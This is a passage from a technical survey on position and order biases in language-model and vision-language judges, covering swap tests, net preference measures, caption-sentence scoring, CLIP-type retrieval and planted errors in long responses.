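and the quality gap is the distance between this win rate and 1/*p*, which is one half for pairs. When they plotted consistency against win rate, the points formed a U shape. Consistency was lowest for models that won about half the time against the baseline and rose towards both ends. The same shape appeared with three answers.

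Part of this curve follows from how the gap is defined. Suppose a model wins a share *w* of its pairs in both orders and loses a share *l* in both, and the judge never declares a tie. Consistency is then *w* + *l*. The win rate is *w* + (1 − *w* − *l*)/2, so the gap between it and one half is |*w* − *l*|/2. Consistency can therefore never be less than twice the gap. A model with a win rate of 90% has a gap of 0.4, so its pairs must be at least 80% consistent however biased the judge is. Near a win rate of one half, this minimum is close to zero, so the low consistency found there is a real result, but the steepness of the curve is weaker evidence about the judge than it seems.

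Evidence that doesn't rely on this measure also supports the finding. Zheng and colleagues varied the opposing model and found that GPT-4's judgments were far more consistent when one answer came from a much weaker model. A cleaner test would measure answer quality with human ratings or with a judge other than the one being tested.

A wider quality gap also weakened judges' preference for one slot, though less reliably. The preference shrank for Claude and Gemini Pro judges, while for GPT judges it stayed close to zero at every gap. This is also partly due to how the preference is defined, since a judge with few flips can't have a large imbalance in their direction.

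Judges with similar overall scores often disagreed about particular pairs, but on more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons, at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict. The comparisons on which judges disagreed most were more prone to position bias. A team could use disagreement between a few cheap judges to decide which pairs need judging in both orders.

### Net preference and flips in the 2026 audit

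Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They report the size of each judge's net preference for one slot over the other, but not which slot it favored. On MT-Bench, this preference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same company could differ widely, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference was 0.125, far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

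Some judges had a low net preference even though they changed many verdicts, because the changes cancelled out. GPT-5.4-mini had a net preference of 0.013 but changed its verdict on 13.7% of pairs. MiniMax M2.7 had a net preference of 0.020 and changed its verdict on 18.1%, almost as many as Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 was low on both measures, at 0.004 and 3.8%.

Some of these cancelling flips are probably random variation. GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7 also had the lowest agreement with themselves when the order stayed the same, about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B had the highest, at 0.992, yet its verdicts still depended heavily on order. Repeating a prompt therefore cannot replace the swap test, because a judge that always chose the first slot would also agree with itself perfectly.

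The high scores have a different problem. With forced choices, the net preference cannot exceed half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate was 18.9%, so its net preference should be at most 0.095, but the reported figure is twice that. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed half their own flip rate. The two figures come from separate runs, but Qwen 3 8B's verdicts varied too little between runs to account for the difference.

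Ties probably explain this, since MT-Bench allows them. Norman and colleagues define the measure as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts in which the first slot wins. If ties count as verdicts that the first slot did not win, a judge that declares ties 20% of the time and otherwise splits evenly scores 0.10 without favouring either slot, because each slot wins only 40% of verdicts. Leaving ties out of the total can also push the score above the limit. The score of 0.192 therefore doesn't show that Qwen 3 8B picked the first slot 69% of the time, and the ranking of judges may partly reflect how often they declared ties. The flip rates are easier to interpret.

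Norman and colleagues also ran the swap test on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items in which one answer is objectively correct. The median flip rate across judges rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17%. The rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, but fell from under 4% to about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This pattern fits the quality-gap finding if the gap means the difference the judge can detect. A judge that can solve the problem can easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one, but the two look alike to a judge that can't. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini were among the least accurate. However, flips themselves lower accuracy, so the figures don't show whether weaker problem-solving causes the flips or the flips cause the lower accuracy.

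### Reasoning models with little or no reasoning

Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before answering would each have a net preference below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.094. They conclude that reasoning models have less position bias than cheaper ones but still have some.

The experiment supports only weak conclusions about reasoning, because Norman and colleagues turned most of it off. They did this to keep conditions similar across judges and to prevent replies from running out of space before the verdict. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran with no reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small allowance of 128 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

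Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest net preference of all 21 judges, had the same reasoning allowance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had none and came second from the bottom. A little reasoning may have helped, but the Pro models are also more capable than Flash, and the problem with ties affects these scores too. Running one model with reasoning on and off, in both orders, would show whether reasoning helps.

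### One model leaning both ways

GPT-4o-mini appears to favour the first answer in one 2026 study and clearly favours the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the model compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. Its majority verdict was "A" on 21 of them, a split that chance would produce about one time in forty. GPT-4.1-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 17, which is well within the range expected by chance.

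The design doesn't isolate position, although the paper presents this result as a preference for the first slot. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, wrote every answer A, and the larger GPT-4o wrote every answer B. The paper also uses "A" for both the answer shown first and GPT-4o-mini's answer, even though it describes the order as random in each trial. If "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the result shows that the judge preferred its own answers.

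If the letters stand for slots, the result is more extreme than the paper suggests. GPT-4o-mini gave the same letter in all 50 trials on 11 questions. With a random order, it would have had to pick the same slot every time, whichever answer was there. The author, Abel Yagubyan, acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own answers may explain part of the result. However, the model did not rate its own answers significantly higher when it scored answers one at a time, which counts against that explanation.

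The second study, *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence. It used SummEval, a collection of news articles with summaries by 16 systems and human quality ratings. GPT-4o-mini compared 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders, and its verdict changed on 329 pairs. In 273 of these it picked the second slot both times, in 27 it picked the first slot both times, and in the other 29 it declared a tie in one order. It therefore chose the second slot in 91% of the 300 pairs where it picked the same slot both times.

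Claude Haiku 4.5 had a far more extreme bias. Its verdict changed on 908 pairs, and it chose the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict changed on 142 pairs, and it chose the second slot both times on 68 and the first on 38.

Norman and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, and on MT-Bench it changed its verdict on only 12.3% of pairs, compared with about 90% on Zhang and colleagues' summary task. A low flip rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another task. The difference may come partly from Zhang and colleagues' prompt, which allowed only a single letter as a reply. Wang and colleagues had found that ChatGPT was less sensitive to order when it wrote an explanation first. Summaries of one article may also be closer in quality than answers to a chat question, and the position of the article in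 the prompt may matter too.

| Judge | Task | Measure | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 18% flips, fairness +0.02 | Nearly even | Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | DevBench | 17% flips, fairness −0.13 | First | Shi and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | MT-Bench | 43% flips, fairness +0.30 | Second | Shi and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | DevBench | 34% flips, fairness −0.05 | First, slightly | Shi and colleagues |
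| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | 12.7% flips, net preference 0.047 | Not reported | Norman and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 mixed questions | "A" wins the majority on 21 | First, or its own answer | *The Coin Flip Judge?* |
| GPT-4o-mini | SummEval | 273 second-slot cases, 27 first-slot | Second | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-Bench | 12.3% flips, net preference 0.041 | Not reported | Norman and colleagues |
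| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SummEval | 794 second-slot cases, 1 first-slot | Second | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SummEval | 68 second-slot cases, 38 first-slot | Second, weakly | Zhang and colleagues |

### How swapped pairs identify a position term

BayesJudge is a statistical model that combines verdicts from people and from model judges. It gives each pair a number *θ* for how much better A is than B and a number *τ* for how likely a tie is. Each judge has a number *β* for its position bias, positive if it favours the first slot. The chances of the three verdicts are proportional to these weights:

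| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | e^(*θ* + *β*) | e^*τ* | e^(−*θ* − *β*) |
| B shown first | e^(*θ* − *β*) | e^*τ* | e^(−*θ* + *β*) |

Apart from the ties, this is the model from the discussion of averaging, with *d* = 2*θ* and *b* = 2*β*. The tie term drops out of the log-odds of A beating B, which are 2*θ* + 2*β* when A is first and 2*θ* − 2*β* when B is first. A quarter of their sum is *θ*, and a quarter of their difference is *β*. If A always comes first, we can estimate only *θ* + *β*, so we can't distinguish a slightly better answer from a slightly biased judge.

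The judges in the experiment returned letters, so Zhang and colleagues had no log-odds to subtract. They started with a guess that *β* was near zero and updated it after each swapped pair. Their estimates were −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the plausible range for DeepSeek-V4-Flash included zero. At these values, leaving ties aside, the judges would choose the second of two equally good summaries 76%, 99% and 55% of the time, respectively.

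The counts of one-sided cases give a quick check on the full model's estimates of *β*. If the two verdicts are independent, we can multiply the weights for the two orders. The chance of picking the first slot twice is then proportional to e^(2*β*), and the chance of picking the second slot twice to e^(−2*β*). Quality cancels out, so the ratio of first-slot to second-slot cases is e^(4*β*) for any mix of good and bad summaries. For GPT-4o-mini, a quarter of the logarithm of 27/273 is −0.58, almost exactly the full model's estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's counts give −0.15. Claude Haiku 4.5's give −1.67, but that figure depends on a single first-slot case.

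The full procedure can understate a strong bias. Zhang and colleagues recovered a *β* of 1.40 for a simulated judge whose true *β* was 2.0, and 0.01 for a simulated judge without bias. The position term modestly improved predictions of unseen SummEval verdicts. Removing it lowered the average probability that the model gave to the verdicts on a pair by about 12%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining judges with different biases lets their order effects cancel. But all three judges in this experiment favoured the summary shown second, so a panel of them would have kept that bias if it saw each pair in only one order.

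### Judges that compare answers about an image

Position bias also affects vision-language judges when a prompt contains an image and two answers about it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen et al., 2024) introduced an early benchmark for these judges, covering scoring of single answers, pairwise comparison and ranking.

In a 2025 paper also called *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters as judges on chart tasks. Each judge saw a chart with two captions or two answers to an open-ended question, one from Gemini 1.0 Pro and one from Claude 3 Haiku, and picked the better one. To measure position bias, the team swapped the order of the responses and recorded how often the decision changed (the flip rate). They report that a preference for certain positions persists even among judges that do well overall.

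Accuracy in that study means agreement with two larger models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B. The best small judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, agreed with them on 79.5% of comparisons for chart questions. Some of that agreement could come from a shared order bias, because a small judge that favors the same position as the reference model will agree with it more often. Two of the small models scored 0% because their replies did not follow the required format. Format failures also complicate the swap test, which requires a readable verdict in both orders.

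Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 25 languages in *Lost in Translation*. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, has more than 60,000 pairs of answers about photographs, charts and other images. They used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the pairs from English so that each judge compared the same answers in every language. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared two descriptions of a dog tied to a bench and picked the correct one in English but the wrong one in French.

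They tested 22 judges in both orders and defined position bias as the difference in accuracy between the orders. This measure differs from both the flip rate and the net preference, and it depends on how often the correct answer comes first in the original order. Let *f* be the share of pairs where it does. Suppose a judge is right with probability *u* when the correct answer is first and *v* when it is second. Its accuracy is *fu* + (1 − *f*)*v* in the original order and *fv* + (1 − *f*)*u* after the swap, so the difference is (2*f* − 1)(*u* − *v*).

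The change in accuracy when the two answers are swapped captures the whole effect if the correct answer always comes first in the original order, but it is zero for any judge if correct answers are evenly divided between the slots. A judge that always answered "A" would be right half the time in both orders and appear to have no position bias. Shuffling the answers, which is good practice in a benchmark, makes this measure useless. Comparing accuracy when the correct answer is first with accuracy when it is second avoids the problem.

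The accuracy figures average the two orders. A judge that picks the same slot in both orders gets one verdict right and one wrong, so a preference for one slot cannot push its accuracy below 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged only 40.8% on the general image questions, so it must have chosen the wrong answer in both orders on many pairs or given replies that the scoring program could not read, which Laskar and colleagues count as wrong. GPT-5 averaged 81.3%, with little difference between English (81.7%) and Kazakh (80.6%).

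*CapArena* (2025) collected human votes on more than 6,000 pairs of detailed captions, each pair describing the same image. Researchers can use votes like these to check whether a vision-language judge prefers the captions that people prefer. To measure how much of the judge's disagreement with people comes from caption order, they still have to present each pair in both orders.

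## Why early sentences of image captions score higher

HalDec-Bench tests judges on one caption sentence at a time, since a verdict on two whole captions does not show which sentences are wrong. Saito and colleagues found that the judges scored sentences from the start of a caption higher than later ones, whether the sentences were right or wrong.

### One sentence and one image at a time

The first version of the benchmark *AlignBench* (2025) had about 89,000 labelled sentences, and the current one has about 104,000. Ten vision-language models wrote about 93,000 of the current sentences as captions for existing images. For the other 11,000, GPT-4o-mini wrote short scene descriptions, five image generators made images from them, and annotators checked each sentence against the resulting image.

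The annotators marked each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. A sentence counts as incorrect if any part is wrong, and many mistakes are small, such as a wrong colour or a person facing the wrong way. Sentences marked unknown, for instance because an object was too small to make out, do not count. When Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 sentences, they agreed with 97% of the labels. The captioning models got 85% of their sentences right, ranging from 73.4% for ShareGPT's captioner to 93.5% for GPT-5.

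The judge receives an image and a single sentence, and must score from 0 to 100 how correctly the sentence describes the image before giving its reasons. The main measure of a judge is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. In the first version, GPT-4o averaged 66.1% and the larger Llama-4 model 76.2%, so incorrect sentences often outscored correct ones.

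The team averaged the scores that GPT-4o and Llama-4 gave to sentences at each position in the caption, keeping correct and incorrect sentences separate. In both groups, both judges gave higher scores to sentences near the beginning.

The size of the effect is less clear than its direction, because the paper shows the averages only in a two-panel graph, without giving the numbers. The text describes the right-hand panel as a plot of the likelihood a language model assigns to each sentence, but the caption labels it as Llama-4's scores, with GPT-4o's on the left. The benchmark's project page matches the caption.

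Since the judge saw each sentence alone, shuffling the captions would not change any score, apart from random variation. Judging the captions in several orders therefore can't correct this bias, although it can help when a judge compares two captions in one prompt.

Saito and colleagues also tried giving the judge all the preceding sentences, to indicate how far into the caption the sentence was. The added context did not clearly help. GPT-5-mini's AUROC rose by 1.1 points on ShareGPT's captions but fell by 0.7 on LLaVA's and 1.6 on CogVLM's. Llama-4 lost 3.7 points on CogVLM's captions, and the longer prompts led it to give more replies that the scoring program could not read. These figures pool all positions, so they don't show whether context strengthened or weakened the preference for early sentences.

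### The explanation from general wording

Saito and colleagues suggest that early sentences score higher because they are more general. Opening sentences tend to give an overview ("The image shows a busy street market"), and models may score such sentences higher, whether or not they are correct, because their training data contain so many of them.

Their evidence comes from likelihood, the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence, word by word. Given the image as well, Llama-4 assigned first sentences a higher likelihood than later ones. In a second test, the team paired sentences with random images to measure how plausible the wording was on its own, and incorrect sentences had a higher likelihood than correct ones. Earlier work offers a reason for this. Captioning models often make mistakes when they make too little use of the image and write what would normally come next,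 so those mistakes are bound to sound plausible.

The second result shows that a judge could favor wrong sentences because of their wording. But it also implies that a judge scoring by likelihood alone would rank wrong sentences above right ones, giving it an AUROC below 50%. Llama-4's AUROC was around 80% on ShareGPT's and LLaVA's captions, and the team accepts that the judge must rely on more than likelihood.

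The two results are also in tension. First sentences have a high likelihood and are usually right, but across the whole set, sentences with a higher likelihood are wrong more often. A direct test would compare sentences with the same position and label to see whether the more likely ones score higher. A better test would put the same mistake into a general sentence and a detailed one about the same image.

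### How much of the higher score is deserved

The first sentences of captions are wrong less often than later ones, so a good judge should give them a higher average score. Across the captioning models in HalDec-Bench, errors are most frequent in the second to fourth sentences and become rarer again after the sixth, where captions often close with general remarks.

In an invented example, 5 of 100 first sentences and 20 of 100 third sentences are wrong. One judge treats both positions alike, while another is lenient towards wrong first sentences.

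| | First sentences | Third sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 5 | 20 |
| Even-handed judge: score if right | 90 | 90 |
| Even-handed judge: score if wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Even-handed judge: average | 87.5 | 80 |
| Lenient judge: score if right | 90 | 90 |
| Lenient judge: score if wrong | 70 | 40 |
| Lenient judge: average | 89 | 80 |

The even-handed judge still gives first sentences 7.5 points more on average. The lenient judge gives wrong first sentences 30 extra points, but so few first sentences are wrong that this raises their average by only 1.5 points. The overall average is therefore almost useless for measuring the bias, which is why the separate scores for incorrect sentences matter.

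Even those scores need careful interpretation, because a judge that makes the best possible use of its information can produce the same pattern. In an example with the same invented error rates, the judge's score is its estimate of the chance that the sentence is right. It detects something suspicious in 70% of wrong sentences and 10% of right ones, at either position. It can also tell an overview from a detail by the wording, and it has the error rate for each.

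On average, 9.5 right and 3.5 wrong first sentences look suspicious. A suspicious first sentence is therefore right 73% of the time, and the judge gives it a score of 73. Among third sentences, 8 right and 14 wrong ones look suspicious, so a suspicious one gets 36. Sentences that don't look suspicious get 98 if they come first and 92 if they come third.

| Average score | First sentences | Third sentences |
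|---|---|---|
| Right | 96 | 87 |
| Wrong | 81 | 53 |

Early sentences score higher in both groups, as in HalDec-Bench, even though this judge's estimates are accurate at both positions. To test whether a real judge overrates early sentences, one could take sentences with the same score, say 80, and use the labels in HalDec-Bench to check whether the early ones are right less often than the late ones.

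The pattern is a problem for a data filter either way. With a cut-off of 70, the judge in the example would keep all 100 first sentences, including the 5 wrong ones. It would drop 14 of the 20 wrong third sentences, along with 8 right ones.

Several other things could raise the scores of wrong first sentences:

- Early errors may be subtler. An overview that gets the place, the weather and the main object right but miscounts the people is wrong by the benchmark's rule, yet a judge with a 100-point scale may give it partial credit. A later sentence that makes a single claim has nothing else to earn credit for.
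- The kinds of error may differ. Judges did worst on wrong directions and wrong numbers, so a position with more of these would have higher scores for its wrong sentences.
- Labelling mistakes matter more where errors are rare. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of right sentences as incorrect, then at the invented rates about 16% of the "incorrect" first sentences would really be right, compared with 4% of the third. The authors reviewed by hand any sentence that a trusted annotator had called incorrect, which should keep this effect small.
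- Late positions contain a different mix of captions. CogVLM wrote 3.7 sentences per image and ShareGPT's captioner 8.8, so ShareGPT supplies far more of the late sentences. Its errors are also easier to spot, with an AUROC of 75.8% for GPT-4o as the judge, against 69.7% on CogVLM's captions. Pooling the captions would then lower the scores of late errors.

HalDec-Bench labels the type of each error, the words that contain it, and the model that wrote the caption. Comparing errors of the same type and length from the same model would remove most of these differences.

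The bias can also affect what a filter keeps. When Saito and colleagues kept the 20% of sentences that Llama-4 scored highest, the share of wrong sentences in GPT-4o's captions fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. A cut that strict may also keep overviews more often than details. In another test, they trained an image-text model on about a million captions that a judge had selected from five million. This model was mostly better at matching images with captions than one trained on a random selection, but the test sets, COCO and Flickr8k, have short captions, so they wouldn't reveal a loss of detail.

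### Errors and filler along a caption

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how captions change from start to end. A language model split long human descriptions of 198 images into separate claims. A second model read a machine-written caption for each image, marked each claim as supported, contradicted or missing, and quoted the words it relied on.

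These quotations determine each sentence's label. A sentence is supported if it backs at least one claim, contradicted if it only conflicts with claims, and generic if it does neither. The team then split each caption into quarters by sentence and calculated the share of each label, giving more weight to claims about fine detail.

In all six captioning models, contradicted content was more common in the middle of the caption than in the first quarter. The difference averaged 10 percentage points and ranged from 6.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B to 21.6 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. In the middle, the models start describing small objects, attributes and relations. The higher rate of contradicted content in the middle agrees with the human labels in HalDec-Bench, where errors peak after the opening sentence.

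Generic content rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last, while supported content fell from 53% to 33%. Contradicted content, which makes up the rest, was nearly the same in both, at 37% and 39%. In three of the six models, it was slightly lower in the last quarter than in the first. The captions tend to end with remarks about a calm or pleasant atmosphere, which no claim in the reference can confirm or refute.

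Hu and colleagues' "generic" sentences differ from the kind Saito and colleagues describe. An opening such as "Three giraffes stand in an enclosure" is general but easy to check, and it would normally count as supported. By Hu and colleagues' definition, generic text is rarest at the start. If judges favor any vague, fluent sentence, closing remarks should score about as well as openings, but if they favor familiar overviews of the scene, only openings should score high. The scores of closing sentences in HalDec-Bench could help decide between these explanations.

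The percentages are less reliable than how they change along the caption. The 37% share marked as contradicted in the first quarter is far above the error rates in HalDec-Bench, partly because Hu and colleagues check captions against a written description rather than the image. A mistake in the description can make a true sentence look false, and a true detail that the description leaves out can count as generic. The models' markings agreed closely with people's on 347 claims, at 0.89 and 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this agreement does not rule out errors in the descriptions.

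The team also ran the human descriptions through the same procedure and found neither pattern. The contradiction pattern was almost certain to be absent, since each description served as its own reference. The support result is still informative, because 94.5% of the content in the last quarter counted as supported, and a checking model that overlooked late text would have produced a much lower figure.

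Where errors occur in a caption also depends on how the captioner was trained. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with one reward for supported detail in the middle of a caption and a separate penalty for filler at the end. The excess of contradicted content in the middle fell from 9.6 to 3.6 points. A single reward that grew towards the end of the caption reduced filler slightly more, but contradicted content in the last quarter was 29.1%, compared with 23.5% with the separate reward and penalty. A judge that has learned to rate openings as more reliable than the middle could therefore be wrong about captions from a differently trained model.

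### Moving and removing the opening sentence

HalDec-Bench did not move any text, but researchers have done so with another kind of model used to score captions. These models, CLIP and its relatives, have one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of the two embeddings measures how well the text fits the image. These models are poor at finding small mistakes. In the first version of HalDec-Bench, two of them had average AUROCs of 50.7% and 52.9%, hardly better than guessing.

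When such a model scores a whole caption, it reads the sentences in order, so a sentence's position can directly affect the score. The usual test is retrieval, in which the model receives a caption and picks the matching image from thousands. This test measures how much weight early content carries, not whether the model is biased toward early sentences.

In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to read up to 248 tokens instead of 77. They used DOCCI, a set of images with detailed descriptions that nearly always open with a one-sentence summary. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered the share of correct matches by 9.7 percentage points, and removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points.

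The supplement to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* repeats the test on larger models, including DeBias-CLIP, which the team trained to reduce the effect.

| Model | First and fourth sentences swapped | First sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | −8.7 | −18.3 |
| TULIP | −7.3 | −16.1 |
| SmartCLIP | −6.9 | −15.9 |
| DeBias-CLIP | −2.0 | −12.1 |

The swap is a better test of position than removing a sentence because the caption keeps all its words. Removal also takes away information that any reader would miss, which probably explains much of the loss, since even DeBias-CLIP lost 12.1 points. The swap has a smaller flaw, which is that the fourth sentence may refer back to something in the first and make less sense at the start.

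A third test avoids this by keeping the sentences in order. Lavoie and colleagues put between one and five copies of "This is a photo." before the first two sentences of each description. The copies add no information and only push the description further back. Accuracy fell for all four models tested, most of all for SigLIP and SigLIP2, which Google trained on similar data with a different objective. Five copies would push many captions past SigLIP's limit of 64 tokens and cut off their ends, but the drop was already large with one or two copies.

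Swapping just the first two sentences also lowered accuracy on DOCCI, by up to 8.5 points for SigLIP2. For the SigLIP models, the swap cancelled the benefit of having a second sentence. The one exception was on Urban1k, a dataset of mostly street scenes, where the swap changed the original CLIP's accuracy at finding images by only +0.1 points. The supplement to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* suggests that this may be because CLIP's accuracy on Urban1k is generally low. It also notes that many street scenes probably have similar summaries, which makes the second sentence essential for telling them apart.

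### Separating content from position

A caption's opening sentences carry the most information, so a model might do best with the normal order for that reason alone. In *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, Wu and Albreiki (2026) separated the effect of position from that of content. They cut each Urban1k caption into six equal segments, kept one, and replaced the others with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. They then moved the remaining segment through all six positions.

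When segments were compared in the same position, the first segment of the original caption gave the best retrieval, so it does carry the most useful content. But every segment, even one from the end of the caption, gave its best retrieval when placed at the start. Long-CLIP found the right image for 58.1% of captions when the original first segment was at the start, and for 27.8% when it was at the end.

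Some of the drop could occur because a row of padding tokens before the text is an unusual input. Wu and Albreiki repeated the test with "Lorem ipsum" dummy text instead of padding and found a similar trend. Dummy text is also unusual, but the sentence swaps used ordinary captions. Together, these results are strong evidence that position itself affects the models' scores.

Tests on images give a further reason to separate the effects of content and position. When Wu and Albreiki cut images into seven segments and moved one of them around, Long-CLIP usually did best with that segment at the beginning or the end, even though the centre of these images is the most informative part. For images, at least, the model's position bias does not simply follow where the information usually is.

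### Training captions and position encoding

Training captions account for part of the effect. CLIP's contrastive training teaches it to give each image in a batch a higher similarity to its own caption than to any other. In the batches of 256 that Lavoie and colleagues used, a good summary is often enough to tell one image from the other 255, so the model can do well in training without learning much from the rest of the caption. Long-CLIP's training adds to the effect because it matches each image to the first sentence alone as well as to the full caption.

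A measurement on DOCCI fits this account well. Long-CLIP's average similarity between an image and its description was 0.320 for the summary alone and 0.308 for the full text, so adding several sentences of accurate detail slightly lowered the score.

Changing the training captions provides stronger evidence. DeBias-CLIP still trains on the full caption, but instead of also training on the first sentence by itself, it uses a random selection of the other sentences, with padding in front. In the smaller model, this reduced the drop caused by swapping the first and fourth sentences from 9.7 points to 3.5.

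Leaving out the summary improved ordinary retrieval the most, raising Long-CLIP's accuracy from 82.7% to 92.6% on Urban1k and from 75.2% to 80.9% on DOCCI after the same amount of training. Adding the random selection and the padding changed these figures by about a percentage point at most. These results are for captions in their normal order, so they don't show which of the three changes made the model less sensitive to the swap.

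This gives some support to Saito and colleagues' suggestion that judges score overviews higher because of their training data, since training captions affect what CLIP-type models respond to. But the judges in HalDec-Bench are generative models that read one sentence, and no one has run a comparable experiment changing their training captions. One could train a judge on captions with and without opening summaries and see whether wrong overviews still score higher than wrong details.

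Even in CLIP-type models, captions that open with a summary are only part of the cause. Wu and Albreiki trained a version of Long-CLIP on captions with their sentences in random order, so the summary could appear anywhere. Moving the first segment to the end still lowered this version's accuracy by 19.9 points, about a third less than the 30.3-point drop for ordinary Long-CLIP.

Much of the rest may come from earlier training. Long-CLIP and its variants start from CLIP, which learned from short captions. A caption of about 12 tokens fills only the first 12 or so of CLIP's 77 positions, so the model gets little practice with text in later ones. This explanation fits the models that DeBias-CLIP's training helped least. The versions that started from SigLIP and SigLIP2, the most sensitive to padding, still lost 6.1 and 6.5 points after that training when Lavoie and colleagues swapped the sentences.

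How a model represents position may also matter. CLIP and Long-CLIP use absolute encoding, in which the model learns a separate set of numbers for each position and adds it to the token there. Long-CLIP reaches 248 tokens by keeping CLIP's first 20 positions unchanged and stretching the rest to four times their length. TULIP instead uses rotary encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are.

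TULIP compares differently with Long-CLIP in the two studies. In Wu and Albreiki's test, moving the first segment to the third position cut TULIP's accuracy from 66% to 6.5%, while Long-CLIP's fell only from 58.2% to 48.5%. Wu and Albreiki conclude that absolute encoding reduces the bias. In the sentence swap, however, TULIP lost slightly less than Long-CLIP, 7.3 points against 8.7.

The inputs may explain the difference. After the swap, TULIP's input is still continuous text from the first token, whereas in the segment test it begins with a long stretch of padding. The drop to 6.5% may therefore be due more to the padding than to a general tendency to give later text little weight. Wu and Albreiki also compared a large TULIP model with a smaller Long-CLIP, and the two differ in training as well as encoding. Neither study isolates the effect of the encoding, which would require two models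 of the same size, trained on the same captions, that differ only in encoding.

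## Errors planted in long responses, and long documents in swapped order

A judge has many more places to overlook a mistake in a report of several thousand words than in a short caption. To find out where judges overlook mistakes, researchers have planted errors at different points in long responses and checked whether the judge preferred the error-free version. Others have run the ordinary swap test on pairs of long documents.

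### A planted error and its harmless twin

Huang and colleagues built Long-form RewardBench to test reward models on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens, because earlier benchmarks mostly used responses of tens or hundreds of tokens. For the planted-error test, they took 100 instructions from the benchmark, leaving out reasoning problems because an inserted sentence would break the logic of a solution. Gemini 2.5 then answered each instruction at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

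The researchers made two copies of each response. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy, and a similar but true or harmless one at the same place in the other. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text, while the harmful phrases came from a prepared set. Both copies needed an insertion because any added sentence interrupts the text. Otherwise, a judge could prefer the copy without the error just because it read more smoothly.

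A judge is right if it prefers the copy without the error. In the main benchmark, model judges supplied most of the answer key. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that this may build those judges' biases into the key. The objection doesn't apply to planted errors, because the experimenters know which copy contains the error.

The number of insertions grows with length, at one per 1,000 tokens. This could mean that an 8,000-token response contains eight errors at once, or that it yields eight pairs with one error each. Huang and colleagues write that the rule keeps the density of inserted content constant, which suggests the first reading. Their total of 7,200 pairs suggests the second, because 100 instructions × 2 kinds of error × 36 insertions (1 + 2 + … + 8) is exactly 7,200. They also plot accuracy against the error's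 position, which seems hard to do if a response contained eight errors.

The number of planted errors affects how to interpret the results for length. If a long response contains several errors, a judge has more chances to notice one, so a fall in accuracy would understate how often it misses any particular error. With only one error per pair, the judge has to find the same small flaw in more text as the responses get longer.

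### What GPT-4o and the classifier missed

Huang and colleagues gave the pairs to one generative judge, GPT-4o, and one classifier reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. GPT-4o was most accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and its accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. It caught errors at the beginning and end more often than errors in the middle. Length affected the classifier less, but its accuracy depended strongly on where the error was. It did best on errors towards the end and was more likely to miss early ones.

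The results appear only as heat maps, with a coloured cell for each combination of length and position, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so the contrast may come from other differences between these particular models. A better test would train the same base model both as a generative judge and as a classifier.

There is also some evidence from other models that length matters. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) tested critic models, which look for errors in a text, and process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The critics got much worse as the reasoning got longer, while the process reward models stayed about the same. But the process reward models were not necessarily better at finding errors. On calculation errors, one had an F1 score (a measure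 that combines missed errors and false alarms) of 22%, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3 as a critic.

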